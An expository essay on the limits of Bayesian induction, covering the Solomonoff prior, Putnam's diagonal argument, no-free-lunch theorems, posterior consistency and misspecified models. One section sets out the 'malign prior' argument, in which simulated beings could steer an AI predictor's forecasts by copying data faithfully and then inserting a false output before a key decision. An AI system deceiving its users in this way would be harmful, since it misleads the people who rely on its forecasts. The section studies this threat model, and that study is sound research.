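The reasoner who considered only independent tosses could not learn the pattern of the coin that a machine placed so that it alternated forever. After 1,000 symbols, a program meaning "repeat 01" still fits, and may be only 30 bits long. A program that lists those 1,000 symbols and then prints zeros also fits, but needs about 1,030 bits. The first program has about 2^1000 times the weight of the second, so a reasoner using this prior is almost certain that the alternation will continue.

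Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than one. Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970. In Sterkenburg's account, the prior is equivalent to an ordinary Bayesian average over every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with a positive weight on each. These include all computable hypotheses, so the limit on total error applies whenever the data come from a computable process. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write in their textbook that the approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction.

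Sterkenburg doubts that the construction mathematically justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, though many people read it that way. The guarantee comes from the positive weight on every hypothesis, and the proof does not use simplicity. The assumption that the source is computable is also open to question. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who quipped that statisticians can use only what they can compute, but that nature, as far as he knows, is under no such limit.

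### Which machine?

Program length depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits how much. If U and V are two universal machines, and K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x, then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is the length of a program that makes U imitate V. The constant doesn't depend on x. Over a long enough sequence, the difference per symbol shrinks to nothing.

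For any particular prediction, however, the constant can be decisive. One hundred bits is only about thirteen typed characters, and real programs that imitate another computer are far longer. But a difference of 100 bits changes a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a reasoner's prior favours "fair" over the true bias by 10^30 to 1, she needs about 3,400 tosses to reach even odds. If two theories agree about all the data she will ever see, her evidence will never reduce the factor.

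Sterkenburg points out that for any two universal machines fixed in advance, the measures of complexity per symbol converge as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, two machines can be chosen whose measures of its complexity differ by any amount. Even the forecasts of two universal priors don't have to converge for every sequence. Leike and Hutter call the choice of machine a big open question with no answer in sight, and they use this freedom to build a prior that keeps an agent from ever departing from one policy. The problem of the priors therefore becomes the problem of choosing a universal machine, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another.

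### A sequence to defeat every rule

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define by logic how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Putnam wanted such a method to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself, meaning that a computer could follow it. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

Suppose a method meets both conditions. We can use it to build a sequence, starting by running it on the empty sequence and picking a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half. We pick each later symbol the same way, running the method on the sequence so far. A program can follow these steps, so the sequence is a computable pattern. Yet the method never gives the next symbol a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit per symbol forever.

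Suppose each toss lands on the side to which Laplace's rule gives the lower probability, with ties going to tails. The rule starts at 1/2 for heads, so the first toss is tails. The forecast for heads then drops to 1/3, so the second toss is heads. That brings the forecast back to 1/2, and the third toss is tails. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule therefore alternates between tails and heads. A programmer could add alternation to the list of hypotheses, but the improved rule would have a defeating sequence of its own.

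Putnam thought working scientists escape his diagonal argument because they accept the first proposed theory that fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true theory, they will eventually accept it and keep it. Sterkenburg (2018) replies in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that this moves the difficulty to whoever proposes the theories. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a supply that includes them all is not computable. A Bayesian with the same supply of hypotheses would do as well as the scientists.

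The universal prior meets Putnam's first condition but fails the second. Its defenders can reply that a program can approximate M(x) from below, with estimates that only improve. If approximable priors count as legitimate methods, then the universal prior is one of them and does as well as any other, up to a constant. Sterkenburg finds a flaw in this defence. A forecast is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and while the estimates of both parts are rising, their ratio can move either way. A program can therefore approach the right forecast in the limit, but each estimate may be worse than the last. If we admit every method that is computable in this weaker sense, Putnam's construction applies to that wider class too.

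In practice, someone has to decide when to stop the approximation and use the current figure. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable, and there is some simple pattern it fails to predict. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that this is a problem for the usual defence of the prior. Supporters answer the objection that the prior depends on the machine by saying that the differences vanish with enough data, and the objection that nobody can compute it by saying that a computer can approximate it. But the computable approximations aren't guaranteed to converge, so the second answer undermines the first.

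The ceiling on total log loss also holds for a Bayesian average over any list of forecasters, even if none of them is right. On every sequence, its total loss is at most ln(1/w) more than that of a forecaster with starting weight w. This guarantees only that the average does nearly as well as the best forecaster on the list.

### No free lunch

Machine learning has its own impossibility results, the *no-free-lunch theorems* that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts from the previous days whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and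 three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally probable, every rule is wrong half the time on average, including the rule of predicting the opposite of whatever happened before.

The obvious reply is that histories are not all equally probable. Assuming they are amounts to treating each breakfast as a separate toss of a fair coin, the same assumption that kept the raven-watcher's probability at 1/2. Under that assumption, nobody can learn anything about future breakfasts from past ones, so all methods tie.

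Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, answers that this misses the main message. Saying that the true distribution is not uniform doesn't show which method to use, because every distribution that favours one method over a second has a counterpart that favours the second. Averaged over all possible distributions, the methods again perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not persuaded, because this average treats all distributions alike, and Wolpert needs to justify that just as he needed to justify treating all histories alike. They accept the weaker claim, which needs no averaging, that every rule for making predictions from data does badly in some situation where another rule does well.

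*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) examines how real data differ from random data. A random string of 1,000 bits has less than a one in 10^29 chance of having a description 100 bits shorter. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in image and tabular datasets, and the savings were large enough to rule out random labels with extremely high confidence. Networks designed for images even worked on tables of airline delays rearranged as images. Language models assigned higher probability to simple number sequences, and so did untrained models with random weights.

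This is good evidence that a general preference for simplicity suits the problems people have worked on so far. But people tend to collect data in which they expect to find a pattern, and the inference from past data sets to the next one is itself an induction. Sterkenburg adds that "simple" always means simple by some particular measure. Finding that a network's built-in preferences match those of a standard compression program is evidence about that network, but it doesn't show that the network approximates a uniquely correct prior.

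### Hypotheses with agents inside

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has raised a stranger worry: the universal prior might favour hypotheses in which intelligent beings are trying to manipulate its forecasts. Mark Xu gave the argument a full statement in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Imagine that a company feeds an AI system a stream of bits from a camera, forecasts the rest with the universal prior, and makes expensive decisions on the strength of the forecasts. The argument then has five premises:

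1. Some short programs simulate whole universes. The prior penalises length but not running time, so billions of simulated years cost nothing extra.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve, last a long time and gain control over much of their surroundings.
3. Some of them work out that reasoners elsewhere use the universal prior for important decisions, and they care about the results.
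4. They have a way to interfere. "Simulate this universe and print what is written at this spot" is a program, and therefore a hypothesis. If the beings simulate our world too and copy the camera's bits to that spot, their program fits all the data so far.
5. Programs of this kind have at least as much total weight as the honest hypothesis, which simulates our universe and reads off the camera.

If all five hold, the beings can copy the camera faithfully for years and then write something false just before a decision they care about.

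There is an argument for the last premise, though it sounds the least plausible. The honest program has to specify where the camera is, and picking out one place among 10^60 takes about 200 bits. The beings can write at a spot that takes perhaps 30 bits to describe, and they need to imitate only cameras that feed important decisions. If there are a million of those, choosing one takes another 20 bits. With these invented numbers, and if the laws of physics in both programs are equally long, the manipulators' program is 150 bits shorter and has about 10^45 times the weight.

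Evidence would not correct this in time. The odds between the two hypotheses stay fixed as long as the copy is accurate, and only the first false symbol refutes the manipulators' program. The limit on total error still holds, but one error at the right moment may be all the manipulators want.

Critics dispute several of the premises. A short program might also pick out "a camera that feeds important decisions" in our own universe, which would give the honest hypothesis most of the same advantage. The beings also have to predict what a universal prior will do. No computer in their universe can calculate this exactly, so they would have to approximate it, and their approximation would contain simulated beings with still cruder approximations of their own. It isn't clear that any influence survives this regress. And beings in another universe have little reason to interfere with many uses of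 the prior, such as a test of 64 random bits.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than he had before, though he keeps many reservations. The universal prior ignores the fact that its user is a physical system running on a computer inside the world, which Wyeth regards as a mistake that an adversary might exploit. Others think the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior. *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's index of the debate, lists a post in which David Matolcsi treats Christiano's argument as a special case of a simpler one. In the simpler argument, any reasoner who thinks she may be living in a simulation has to consider what its operators want her to believe, whatever prior she uses. If so, a better measure of simplicity would not remove the problem.

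The comparison in the fifth premise depends on the lengths of shortest programs. No algorithm can compute these in general, so neither side can settle the comparison by calculation. A real predictor would also have limited running time, which excludes most programs that simulate a universe from its beginning. The limit may not exclude every hypothesis of this kind, and this matters for proposals that assume a neutral prior, such as that of Bengio and colleagues.

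## When more evidence is guaranteed to bring the truth

People who disagree about priors often take comfort in the idea that enough evidence will make the disagreement irrelevant. Several theorems support this, each under its own conditions. They concern *consistency*, which means that the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of the truth, however small, approaches one as the number of observations grows without limit.

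Freedman's *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) considered independent observations with finitely many possible outcomes, such as coin tosses or throws of a die. It proved that the posterior converges to the truth if and only if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. For a die, *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) also bounds how tightly the posterior concentrates around the observed frequencies, and these bounds hold for every possible sequence of throws. With infinitely many possible outcomes, convergence to the truth is much harder to guarantee.

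### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob's theorem of 1949 puts no limit on the number of outcomes. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that different hypotheses imply different distributions. Under these assumptions, the posterior is consistent at every hypothesis in some set with prior probability one. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof.

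The proof has two steps. First, a reasoner can't expect new evidence to raise or lower her probability for a claim on average, because if she expected a change, she should already have made it. A sequence of probabilities with this property is called a martingale, and with probability one it settles on a limit. Second, the frequencies in an infinite record of observations reveal the true distribution, which identifies the true hypothesis. Her probabilities therefore settle at one for true claims about the hypothesis and at zero for false ones.

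However, "with probability one" refers to the reasoner's own prior. The calculation treats the true hypothesis as a random draw from that prior. Someone who puts all her probability on a coin having a bias of 0.7 satisfies Doob's conditions. She is certain that she will converge to the truth because she is certain that the bias is 0.7, but if the coin is fair, she will never find out.

Miller replies that this is a complaint about a badly chosen prior. If there are finitely many unknown quantities, a prior with positive density everywhere confines the failures to a set of zero volume. But he accepts the criticisms that the theorem doesn't show whether any particular hypothesis belongs to that set, and that with infinitely many unknowns the set can be very large even when the prior looks sensible.

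The assumption of a single distribution matters too. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which the theorem's analogue fails for observations that are independent but differently distributed. To see how this could happen, suppose a sensor's signal halves with each reading while the noise keeps a variance of one. Even an endless series of readings then contains only as much information as one and a third readings at full strength. If the reasoner starts with a normal prior of variance one, her posterior variance falls towards 3/7 rather than zero.

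### When two reasoners come to agree

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two reasoners' forecasts will merge under a condition on what each considers possible. Let P and Q be their probability distributions over the whole infinite sequence of observations. Suppose every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. Then, with probability one under P, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero as the reasoners observe more of the sequence. This includes events that no finite record could settle, such as "there will never be another head".

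P can also be the true distribution. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the condition then holds whenever Q is the forecast of a Bayesian whose prior gives the truth positive weight. According to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), the condition is also essentially necessary.

The two reasoners who watched 998 harmless trials meet the condition in one direction only. One had a uniform prior over harm rates, and the other put half her probability on harm being impossible. If the machine can do harm, the first harmful trial refutes the second reasoner's extra hypothesis, and from then on the two agree exactly. If the machine is perfectly safe, the first reasoner stays certain that harm will happen eventually, however many harmless trials she sees, because she gave zero probability to a harm rate of exactly zero. The second reasoner's probability of eventual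 harm keeps falling, to about one in a million after a million trials. Their opinions about whether the machine will ever do harm therefore move apart, even though their forecasts for the next trial converge.

*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) uses a weaker kind of merging that allows such disagreements. The paper proves that, under continuity conditions, a prior is consistent exactly when every other Bayesian is sure that her forecasts will merge in this weaker sense with the forecasts from that prior. Consistency therefore has a meaning even for subjectivists, who don't believe in a true distribution.

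### Hypotheses near the truth

To find out whether a posterior is consistent at one particular truth, we need a theorem whose probabilities come from the true distribution. Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, supplied it for independent observations from one distribution. Her theorem has two main conditions:

1. For every ε above zero, the prior gives positive probability to hypotheses near the truth whose KL divergence from it is below ε.
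2. Some statistical test can distinguish the truth from all the hypotheses outside a given neighbourhood, with error rates that go to zero uniformly over those hypotheses.

The posterior probability outside the neighbourhood then goes to zero. The proof is a race between two groups of hypotheses. Because the test exists, the average likelihood of the distant hypotheses falls behind that of the truth exponentially, at some rate r per observation. The near hypotheses fall behind too, but at a rate of no more than about ε. If we choose ε smaller than r, then for large enough n

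posterior probability of the distant hypotheses ≤ constant × e^(−n(r−ε))

and the lead of the near hypotheses eventually overcomes any fixed handicap in the prior. How large n must be depends on the truth and on the particular run of data.

The first condition requires more than nearly correct probabilities. A hypothesis can give every outcome a probability within a millionth of the true one and still have infinite KL divergence from the truth, as "harm is impossible" does when harm is rare but possible. Schwartz gives a milder example with one unknown number whose true value is zero. Hypotheses that put the number just above zero give nearly the right probability to every event, but their KL divergence from the truth does not shrink to zero as the number approaches zero. A uniform prior still leads to the truth, but a prior whose density falls fast enough as the number approaches zero does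 not, even though it gives every interval positive probability.

Schwartz's first condition by itself ensures that the posterior gets the probabilities of intervals right, but not the density, the curve showing how probability is spread along the line. Andrew Barron found a counterexample in 1988 in which the truth is uniform between 0 and 1. Half of the prior goes to smooth densities and half to jagged ones, which divide the interval into many equal pieces and have height 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. A jagged density with height 2 at all n observations has 2^n times the likelihood of the truth, and there are so many jagged densities that, as data accumulate, they repeatedly hold almost all of the posterior probability.

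Barron's counterexample is still the only one known under that condition, according to *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (Bariletto and Walker, 2025). Bariletto and Walker show that Barron's posterior is consistent at every other density in his model. They also prove, for a broad class of models, that such a failure requires a prior tuned to the distribution the reasoner is trying to discover. That is a good reason not to worry about Barron's case in practice, but it doesn't apply to priors that violate Schwartz's first condition, as some natural-looking priors do.

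### How the prior wears off

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem also describes the posterior's shape. The version in the textbook chapter *Bayes Procedures* requires a finite number of unknowns, distributions that vary smoothly with them, tests like Schwartz's, and a prior density that is continuous and positive around the truth. With one unknown, the posterior then approaches a bell curve whose centre and variance don't depend on the prior. The centre is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and the variance is 1/(n × I(θ)), where I(θ) is the Fisher information.

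Suppose a coin has a 0.6 probability of landing heads, and exactly 60% of its tosses do. One reasoner has a uniform prior, and another has a prior worth 100 imaginary tosses, half of them heads. After 1,000 real tosses, their estimates are 0.600 and 0.591, a little over half a posterior standard deviation apart. After 100,000 tosses, the difference is about a sixteenth of a standard deviation.

The theorem also implies that a reasoner's 95% interval will contain the truth in about 95% of repeated experiments, once there is enough data. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type* (2021) studies a commonly used prior with infinitely many unknowns. For some true distributions, the posterior converges to the truth, but without a correction its intervals can contain the truth in an arbitrarily small share of experiments.

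None of the four theorems specifies how much evidence convergence requires. A prior equivalent to a hundred million imaginary tosses also satisfies the Bernstein–von Mises conditions, and after 100,000 tosses of the same coin it gives an estimate of 0.5001.

### Settling on the wrong answer

Suppose a machine prints a positive whole number at each trial, distributed like the number of tosses needed to get the first head from a coin with a 1/4 chance of heads. The numbers average 4. The reasoner allows for every distribution over the positive whole numbers. Freedman proved that she can have a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and yet, with probability one, become convinced that the chance of heads is 3/4, which implies an average of 4/3. For any other wrong distribution, some such prior would lead her to it.

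A simple prior of this kind puts half its weight on the wrong distribution and half on truncated copies of the true one. Copy N keeps the true probabilities, slightly rescaled, up to the number N and gives probability zero to anything larger. The copies come arbitrarily close to the truth, so each neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. But the weight of copy N is proportional to e^(−2^N), which shrinks extremely fast as N grows.

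Each time the machine prints a new record high, it rules out all the copies that stop short of that number. After 100 trials the record is typically about 18, and the surviving copies had a total prior weight of roughly e^(−262,000). The data favour them over the wrong distribution by only about 220 nats. As more data come in, the surviving copies become even less probable relative to the wrong distribution. The reasoner is almost certain that the long-run average is 4/3, even though the numbers it sees average 4.

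Every truncated copy has infinite KL divergence from the truth, so the prior violates Schwartz's first condition. Freedman's explanation is that any finite amount of data gives information about only finitely many outcomes, but the conclusions have to cover all of them, so a strong prejudice about the rare outcomes can determine the conclusions.

Bayesians replied that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman therefore looked at one that the statistician Siddhartha Dalal had proposed. The task is to find the centre θ of a set of measurements, each equal to θ plus a random error whose distribution is unknown but symmetric around zero. The prior for θ is a bell curve. The prior for the error distribution is a Dirichlet prior, a standard tool for putting probabilities on whole distributions. Here it is built around the Cauchy distribution, which has a single peak and heavy tails.

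For some error distributions, the posterior for θ behaves as if the errors followed the Cauchy curve itself. It then favours the values of θ that minimise the average of log[1 + (X−θ)²], where X is a measurement. Suppose the true centre is 0 and the errors are +2 or −2 with equal probability. The average is ln 5, or 1.61, at θ = 0, but ln 4, or 1.39, at θ = ±1.73. On average, each measurement favours the two wrong values over the right one by about 0.22 nats, which amounts to a factor of several billion after 100 measurements.

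Diaconis and Freedman smooth this two-point example into a continuous error density with three humps, the highest at the centre. With a lot of data, the Bayes estimate is close to one wrong value about half the time and close to the opposite one the other half, and it keeps moving between them as more data arrive. Both the average and the median of the measurements would have converged to the right answer.

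One objection is that the model doesn't really contain the truth, because a Dirichlet prior produces discrete distributions with probability one and the true errors are continuous. Diaconis and Freedman answer that the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution. They add that the prior gives probability zero to every individual distribution, so a defender can always find some property, after the fact, that separates the troublesome one from the rest.

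### Priors that avoid these failures

Bayesians mainly reply that the reasoner should choose a better prior, and Freedman himself showed how to do this for whole-number outcomes. The reasoner imagines a stick of length one. She breaks off a random fraction as the probability of outcome 1, then a random fraction of what remains as the probability of outcome 2, and so on, with each break independent of the others. Learning the size of each break is then like learning the bias of a coin, which is easy. The fifth break, for example, is how often the outcome is exactly 5 when it is at least 5. A prior of this kind is consistent at every distribution as long as the breaks can take any value and don't leave part of the stick unused. The reasoner can still keep any opinion she likes about the first thousand outcomes and use stick-breaking for the rest, so every prior has a consistent one close to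 it.

Consistency is fragile, however. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, found that mixing a safe prior of this kind with a lump of probability on a single distribution can make it inconsistent. Such mixtures resemble the priors that Jeffreys recommended for testing hypotheses. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, studied learning how a measurement depends on an infinite list of yes-or-no characteristics. Mixtures of bell-shaped priors were consistent for every possible relationship, but mixtures of flat priors were generally inconsistent.

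Choosing a prior by a standard rule does not guarantee that more evidence will bring the truth. Berger (2025) cites a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948. Someone measures each of many objects twice and wants to know the variance of the measurement error, which is the same for all of them. Every new object adds an unknown, its true value. As the number of objects grows, the posterior from the Jeffreys prior concentrates on half the true variance.

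Diaconis and Freedman recommend testing a prior before using it, by inventing data sets and checking whether the resulting posteriors are acceptable. Data from the three-humped density would expose the fault in Dalal's prior. The method depends on someone thinking of the right data set, which gets harder as the number of unknowns grows. Diaconis and Freedman accept that the data will overwhelm the details of the prior in smooth problems with few unknowns, but they warn that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

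### Certain of being calibrated

Perhaps a reasoner doesn't need to find the true distribution if her stated probabilities match what happens. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster is certain she will be calibrated in the long run. Suppose each day scores 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. By her own probabilities, the expected difference between the day's score and her forecast is zero, whatever has happened so far. She therefore gives probability one to the average difference tending to zero as the number of days grows. The same holds for only the days on which she gave rain a 30% chance, provided there are infinitely many of them.

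She has to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that without this feedback a coherent forecaster may not expect to be calibrated. For example, someone who has a uniform prior over a coin's bias and never sees how the tosses land will forecast a 50% chance of heads every time. But she is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will not be 50%, because her prior gives zero probability to a bias of exactly one half.

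Once again the certainty comes from the forecaster's own prior, and it can be misplaced. Oakes (1985) proved that no prior can guarantee calibration on every possible sequence of outcomes. Laplace's rule, for example, is badly miscalibrated on the alternating sequence, to which its uniform prior gives probability zero. Heads never comes up when the rule gives it exactly 50%, and always comes up when the rule gives it less.

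Dawid described the implications for the theory of coherence as "destructive". A forecaster with a terrible record can't treat it as a sign that something is wrong with her prior, because she was certain from the start that her forecasts would be well calibrated in the long run, and updating by Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of one. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* notes that a forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random can do better in some versions of this game against nature, but those forecasts are no longer simply her opinions.

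### Belot's charge of arrogance

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot turned this certainty into an objection to Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. In his example, a reasoner sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. She succeeds if her probability for "periodic" eventually stays on the correct side of one half. Whatever her prior, it gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which she fails.

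Belot calls a prior *open-minded* if no finite string of digits settles the reasoner's opinion for good. A mixture of fair coin tosses and periodic patterns can have this property. An adversary can then keep her changing her mind forever by showing her a repeating pattern until she leans towards "periodic", switching to irregular digits until she leans towards coin tosses, and repeating the process.

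Such sequences are rare by one standard but typical by another. The second standard uses a game in which two players build a sequence by taking turns adding a block of digits of any finite length. A set of sequences is *meagre*, or topologically small, if the second player can always force the finished sequence out of it. Mathematicians call the sequences outside a meagre set typical. On every turn, the second player can add a block that makes an open-minded reasoner change her mind twice. She therefore fails on typical sequences, although she is certain that she will succeed.

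Belot points out that every other open-minded method of judging the sequence also fails on typical sequences. He objects to the Bayesian's certainty that she will reach the truth. Someone comparing priors might sensibly think that one of them is the best available but has some chance of misleading her forever. Once she adopts that prior as a Bayesian, she can no longer think it has any such chance. Belot also finds it implausible that rationality forbids open-minded priors, because a chaotic system can imitate a periodic one for long stretches, and it would be odd if rationality required some finite record to settle whether a system is periodic.

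Freedman had used the same topological standard in 1965 to prove that with infinitely many outcomes, the typical combination of a prior and a truth is inconsistent. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) takes this to show only that Doob's theorem lacks a condition, which a careful choice of prior can supply.

*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* argues against the standard itself. In the same game, the second player can add enough ones to push their frequency above 99% and, in a later turn, enough zeros to push it below 1%. In a typical sequence, then, the frequency never settles. Anyone who based her beliefs on topological size would have to be certain of this before seeing any digits, which is immodest. This reply greatly weakens the appeal to what is "typical", but a Bayesian is still certain that she will reach the truth. She has that certainty whether her prior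 is good or bad, so it can't help her tell which she has.

Adam Elga's 2016 reply, *Bayesian Humility*, gives up *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. The convergence theorems rely on this axiom, but some Bayesians, including de Finetti, never accepted it. Without it, a reasoner can coherently give positive probability to her own permanent failure. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* extends this defence. But Ruobin Gong and colleagues show in the philosophy journal *Ergo* that the "modest" probabilities in both proposals, which allow for such failure, can still converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

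The more recent *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of questions for which convergence to the truth is typical even by Belot's topological standard. It also proves that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which convergence is not typical.

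## Reasoning when no hypothesis is true

The convergence theorems assume that the truth is among the reasoner's hypotheses, or that some of them come as close to it as we like. Scientists often know that this is false of their own models. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, gives the example of a model that relates a tropical storm's maximum wind speed to its minimum air pressure:

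wind speed = α × (1010 − pressure)^n + error

The aim is to estimate the values of α and n from the data. Bayesians assign probabilities to the possible values, even though everyone knows in advance that none of them makes the formula exactly true, because it rests on idealised assumptions that no real storm satisfies.

### What the probabilities could mean

The axioms of probability require anyone who is certain that a hypothesis is false to give it probability zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

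When no hypothesis is true, a reasoner could instead give probabilities to claims of the form "this hypothesis is the best on the list". Vassend objects that such claims don't predict anything. Suppose she considers only two biases for a coin, 0.3 and 0.8. By KL divergence, 0.3 is nearer than 0.8 to any true bias below about 0.56. The claim "0.3 is nearest" therefore doesn't fix the probability of heads, so it provides no likelihood to use in Bayes' rule. She could get one by spreading her probability over all the biases below 0.56, but then she would be using a larger set of hypotheses.

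Vassend prefers to change what the probabilities mean. On one reading, the probability of a hypothesis is the probability that it is the closest to the truth of those considered, though this probability is still assigned to the hypothesis itself, which keeps its ordinary likelihood. On another, from the philosopher Jan Sprenger, it is the probability the hypothesis would have if one of those considered were true. Vassend argues that each reading can be translated into the other, though both need revised axioms. *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022) accepts the basic idea but finds that the technical details need correcting. Vassend also concludes that, on either reading, whether a probability is reasonable depends partly on practical aims. That seems right, since a formula that is close to the truth for ordinary storms may be far from it for the most violent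 ones.

Statisticians have a third answer, which doesn't mention truth at all. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, credits its clearest form to Bissiri and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that the posterior is the solution to an optimisation problem. Let q be any way of distributing probability over the hypotheses. The posterior is the q that minimises

[average under q of −log P(data | θ)] + D(q ‖ prior)

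The first term is small when q puts most of its weight on hypotheses that fit the data, and the second is small when q stays close to the prior. The posterior given by Bayes' rule minimises their sum, whether or not any hypothesis is true. This justifies the posterior only for someone who agrees that log loss is the right measure of fit.

Statisticians also name these situations with terms from a 1994 book by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. *M-closed* means well-specified, and *M-open* describes a misspecified set when nobody can write down the true process. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) lists a third case, *M-complete*, in which the statistician has a fuller model in mind but works with simpler ones for convenience. A reasoner can believe that her set is M-closed when it isn't, and applying Bayes' rule won't reveal the mistake, because the posterior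 probabilities add up to one however badly every hypothesis fits.

### Berk's theorem

If none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior still usually settles somewhere. Take two hypotheses, θ and φ, and independent observations from P*. The average amount that one observation adds to the log-odds of θ against φ is

average of log [P_θ(x) / P_φ(x)] = D(P* ‖ P_φ) − D(P* ‖ P_θ)

The log-odds therefore drift towards whichever hypothesis has the smaller KL divergence from the truth.

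Let A be the set of hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Berk proved in 1966 that, under regularity conditions, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of A approaches one as observations accumulate. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) notes that for many well-behaved families of distributions, A contains a single hypothesis, and the posterior then converges to it. If several hypotheses tie, the posterior can move back and forth between them forever, as *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) points out. With infinitely many hypotheses, the regularity conditions can fail, and the posterior can then fail to converge even to the nearest hypothesis.

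Suppose the coin is fair and the reasoner gives equal prior probability to a 0.3 and a 0.8 chance of heads. The KL divergence of the truth from 0.3 is 0.087 nats, and from 0.8 it is 0.223 nats, so the log-odds move towards 0.3 by an average of 0.136 nats per toss. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds for 0.3 are about 800,000 to 1. She is practically certain that tails has a 70% chance, so she will pay 65 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next toss lands tails. She expects to gain five cents on each ticket, but on average she loses fifteen. Further tosses will only make her more confident. Jewson points out that the influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally can't fix a misspecified model. A system that infers what people want from a list of possible preferences could become just as sure of a wrong answer if the list left out their real preferences.

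If the bias were 0.3, the probability of 50 or more heads in 100 tosses would be about 1 in 45,000, so a statistician who calculates this will suspect that the list of hypotheses is incomplete. This calculation compares the data with a single hypothesis, whereas the posterior only compares the hypotheses with each other. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* argues that Bayesians need such checks because they know that their models are wrong, and describes the checks as non-Bayesian.

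### Near in the wrong respect

The hypothesis nearest to the truth in KL divergence may be a poor guide to a decision, because the divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts all of the data, including details that don't affect the decision.

Suppose a machine displays a high or low reading on each trial, with equal probability, and independently causes harm in one trial in a thousand. A reasoner has two hypotheses about it, both false. The first gets the readings right but puts the risk of harm at one in a million. The second gets the risk right but says that 60% of the readings are high. The KL divergence of the truth from the first hypothesis is 0.006 nats per trial, and from the second it is 0.020, so by Berk's theorem the posterior concentrates on the first. After 1,000 trials with 500 high readings and one harm, the odds favour the first hypothesis by about two million to one,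 even though the harm favoured the second by a thousand to one. A reasoner who only wants to know whether the machine is safe therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of a thousand.

KL divergence can also give too much weight to a few unusual observations. Jewson explains that log loss grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so the nearest hypothesis can depend heavily on outliers. Suppose 99% of a sensor's readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault makes the other 1% read exactly 100. If every hypothesis is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the nearest one is centred on the overall average, which is 1. The posterior therefore settles one standard deviation away from the centre of 99% of the readings. A curve centred on 0 would fit those readings better, but the even lower probability it gives the faulty ones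 outweighs this.

### Certainty by chance

When two false hypotheses are equally far from the truth, which one the reasoner comes to favor depends only on chance. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call this the fair-coin paradox. The coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.6, and gives them equal prior probability. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 to the log-odds in favor of 0.6, and each tail subtracts the same amount. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift.

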